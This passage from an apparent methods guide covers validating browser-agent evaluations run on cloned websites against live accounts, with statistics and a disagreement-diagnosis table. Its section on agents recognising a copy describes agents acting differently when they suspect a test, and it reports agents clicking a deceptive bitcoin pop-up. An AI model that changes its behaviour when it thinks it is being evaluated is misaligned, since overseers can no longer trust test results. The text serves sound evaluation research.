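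Refreshing can be dangerous inside an account, even though it is good advice for someone reading a page. If the connection drops just after the agent presses "Pay", the shop may already have taken the money. The agent should check the order history before sending the form again, because resending it could charge the customer twice. An evaluator can test this on a clone by letting the server process the request and then blocking its reply. On the gym site, a good agent would open the account page and see that the membership has already ended.

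Kara and colleagues also showed the agents a pop-up promising free bitcoin, with a large "Accept" button that led to another website. The GPT-4o agent clicked the button in 109 of REAL's 112 tasks, and the other two models clicked it in 97 and 110. Tests on a copy without such pop-ups would not have revealed this weakness.

Sites also get redesigned. In TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino gave agents the same 231 goals on three sites, each in six designs from different periods of the web. When Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with marked elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the design. When it read the page's code instead, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%. People succeeded 97.1% of the time with every design.

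Training on a single design made agents more sensitive to design changes. A small Qwen model initially scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on a modern one. After training on only the oldest design, it scored 23.0% and 9.7%. Training on five designs brought it to 29.7% on a sixth it had never seen. These are small models with low scores, and the six designs span decades, so a typical redesign should matter less to a strong agent. Even so, if an agent learned a site from one clone, its score may drop more than other agents' scores when the real site changes.

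Some benchmarks also log the agent in before it starts. WebHarbor turned off this automatic login for 226 WebArena tasks and put the username and password in the task instead. The four small agents' scores fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points. A real login may also require a code sent by text message, which would probably lower scores further.

### Agents that recognise a copy

An agent might also behave differently because it recognises that the site isn't real. There are often clues, such as a shop called Omnizon that looks like Amazon, a web address that points to the evaluator's own computer, or a date that never changes. The agent may then press "Confirm" without asking because it thinks nothing is at stake, or ask more often than it would in a real account because it suspects someone is grading its caution.

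Kara and colleagues' pop-up test gives some evidence of how agents react to a fake site. The pop-up's button led to a prank website. In some runs, the agent realised that the site was fake and tried to leave. In others, it carried on with the task there, for example by searching for a laptop. But an agent that recognises a scam may still not realise that it is being tested, and the researchers didn't study whether agents recognised REAL's replicas as replicas.

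None of the comparisons above between copies and live sites separates the effect of an agent recognizing a test from other differences. They don't show how often a browser agent identifies a cloned account as a test, or whether doing so changes how often it asks before an irreversible action.

An evaluator can measure part of the effect with two versions of the same clone. One has obvious clues that it isn't a real site, such as an invented brand and a local address. The other has a realistic name and address, a working clock and an account with years of history. The pages, rules and tasks are otherwise identical. The evaluator then compares how often the agent succeeds, asks for permission and causes side effects in each version. If the results differ, the agent is responding to the clues. If they don't, it may have ignored the clues or recognised both versions as clones, and only runs on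 real accounts can help tell which.

Searching the trajectories for words such as "test", "mock" and "sandbox" can also help identify runs in which the agent suspected it was being tested. The count is a minimum, because the search misses runs in which the agent didn't write down its suspicion.

### A validation procedure

A small sample of live runs can show how far to trust a clone. It works best when each live run has a matching run on the clone, because the evaluator can then trace every difference in outcome to its cause.

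1. Write down the claim, such as "an agent that passes a task on the clone will usually complete it in a real account", and decide what result would count against it.
2. Choose about 40 tasks at random from the clone's set, with fixed shares of look-ups, reversible changes and irreversible actions. Include tasks the agent failed on the clone, or the sample can't reveal where the clone is too hard.
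3. With the site's permission, open test accounts that match the invented ones on the clone, with the same plan and, as far as possible, the same history.
4. Use the same model, harness, instructions and step limit in both places. Run each pair on the same day, with the live run first in half of the pairs.
5. Have a person watch every live run and step in only to prevent harm. Where a real action would affect outsiders, block the final request and compare it with the request the agent sent on the clone.
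6. Grade both runs against the same required, allowed and forbidden changes. The person grading one run shouldn't know the result of the other.

Suppose the results look like this:

| | Succeeded live | Failed live |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the clone | 24 | 8 |
| Failed on the clone | 2 | 6 |

The agent scored 80% on the clone and 65% live. Of the 32 tasks it passed on the clone, it completed 24 (75%) live, though with so few tasks the true rate could be between 58% and 87%. It passed eight tasks only on the clone and two only live. If the two sites were equally difficult, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time, so the sample suggests that the clone is too easy but doesn't prove it.

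Tasks where the live and clone results disagree are more useful than the percentages. To find the cause of a disagreement, the evaluator finds the step where the two runs diverged, then changes one thing at a time. They can repeat the live route on the clone by hand, add a missing pop-up, or have another person grade the run. Repeating both runs shows whether the agent's choices just vary from run to run.

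| Cause | Disagreements | How to confirm it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clone has a wrong rule, such as keeping the locker when the real gym ends it | 3 | The same clicks lead to different records | Correct the rule and rerun every task that depends on it |
| The site blocked the agent | 2 | A person can finish the task from the same account | Report these runs separately |
| The clone lacks a page or interruption | 2 | Adding it to the clone makes the agent fail there too | Keep it in the clone |
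| The clone has a broken function | 1 | A person can't finish the task on the clone | Repair it |
| The grader rejected a valid result | 1 | A second grader accepts it | Correct the success condition and regrade all runs |
| Chance | 1 | The result changes when the evaluator repeats the same run | Run each task several times |

After repairing the clone, the evaluator should validate it on new tasks. Fixing the faults that the original 40 tasks revealed will bring their scores closer to those on real accounts, even if the rest of the clone is still inaccurate.

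To support a claim about rankings, an evaluator has to run at least two agents on the same live tasks and should check whether the agent that scores highest on the clone also scores highest live. One agent's results can't show this, however closely its clone and live scores match.

Forty live runs are also far too few to rule out rare harm. If none causes harm, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. A tighter upper limit requires thousands of runs, which have to be done on the clone, and it applies to real accounts only to the extent that the clone reproduces the situations in which harm occurs. The live sample should therefore include the riskiest kinds of task in the clone's set, even if ordinary users rarely ask for them.

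The result can also become outdated. When the gym redesigns its cancellation page or the agent's developer releases a new model, the evaluator should repeat at least part of the live sample, starting with the tasks where live and test results disagreed last time.
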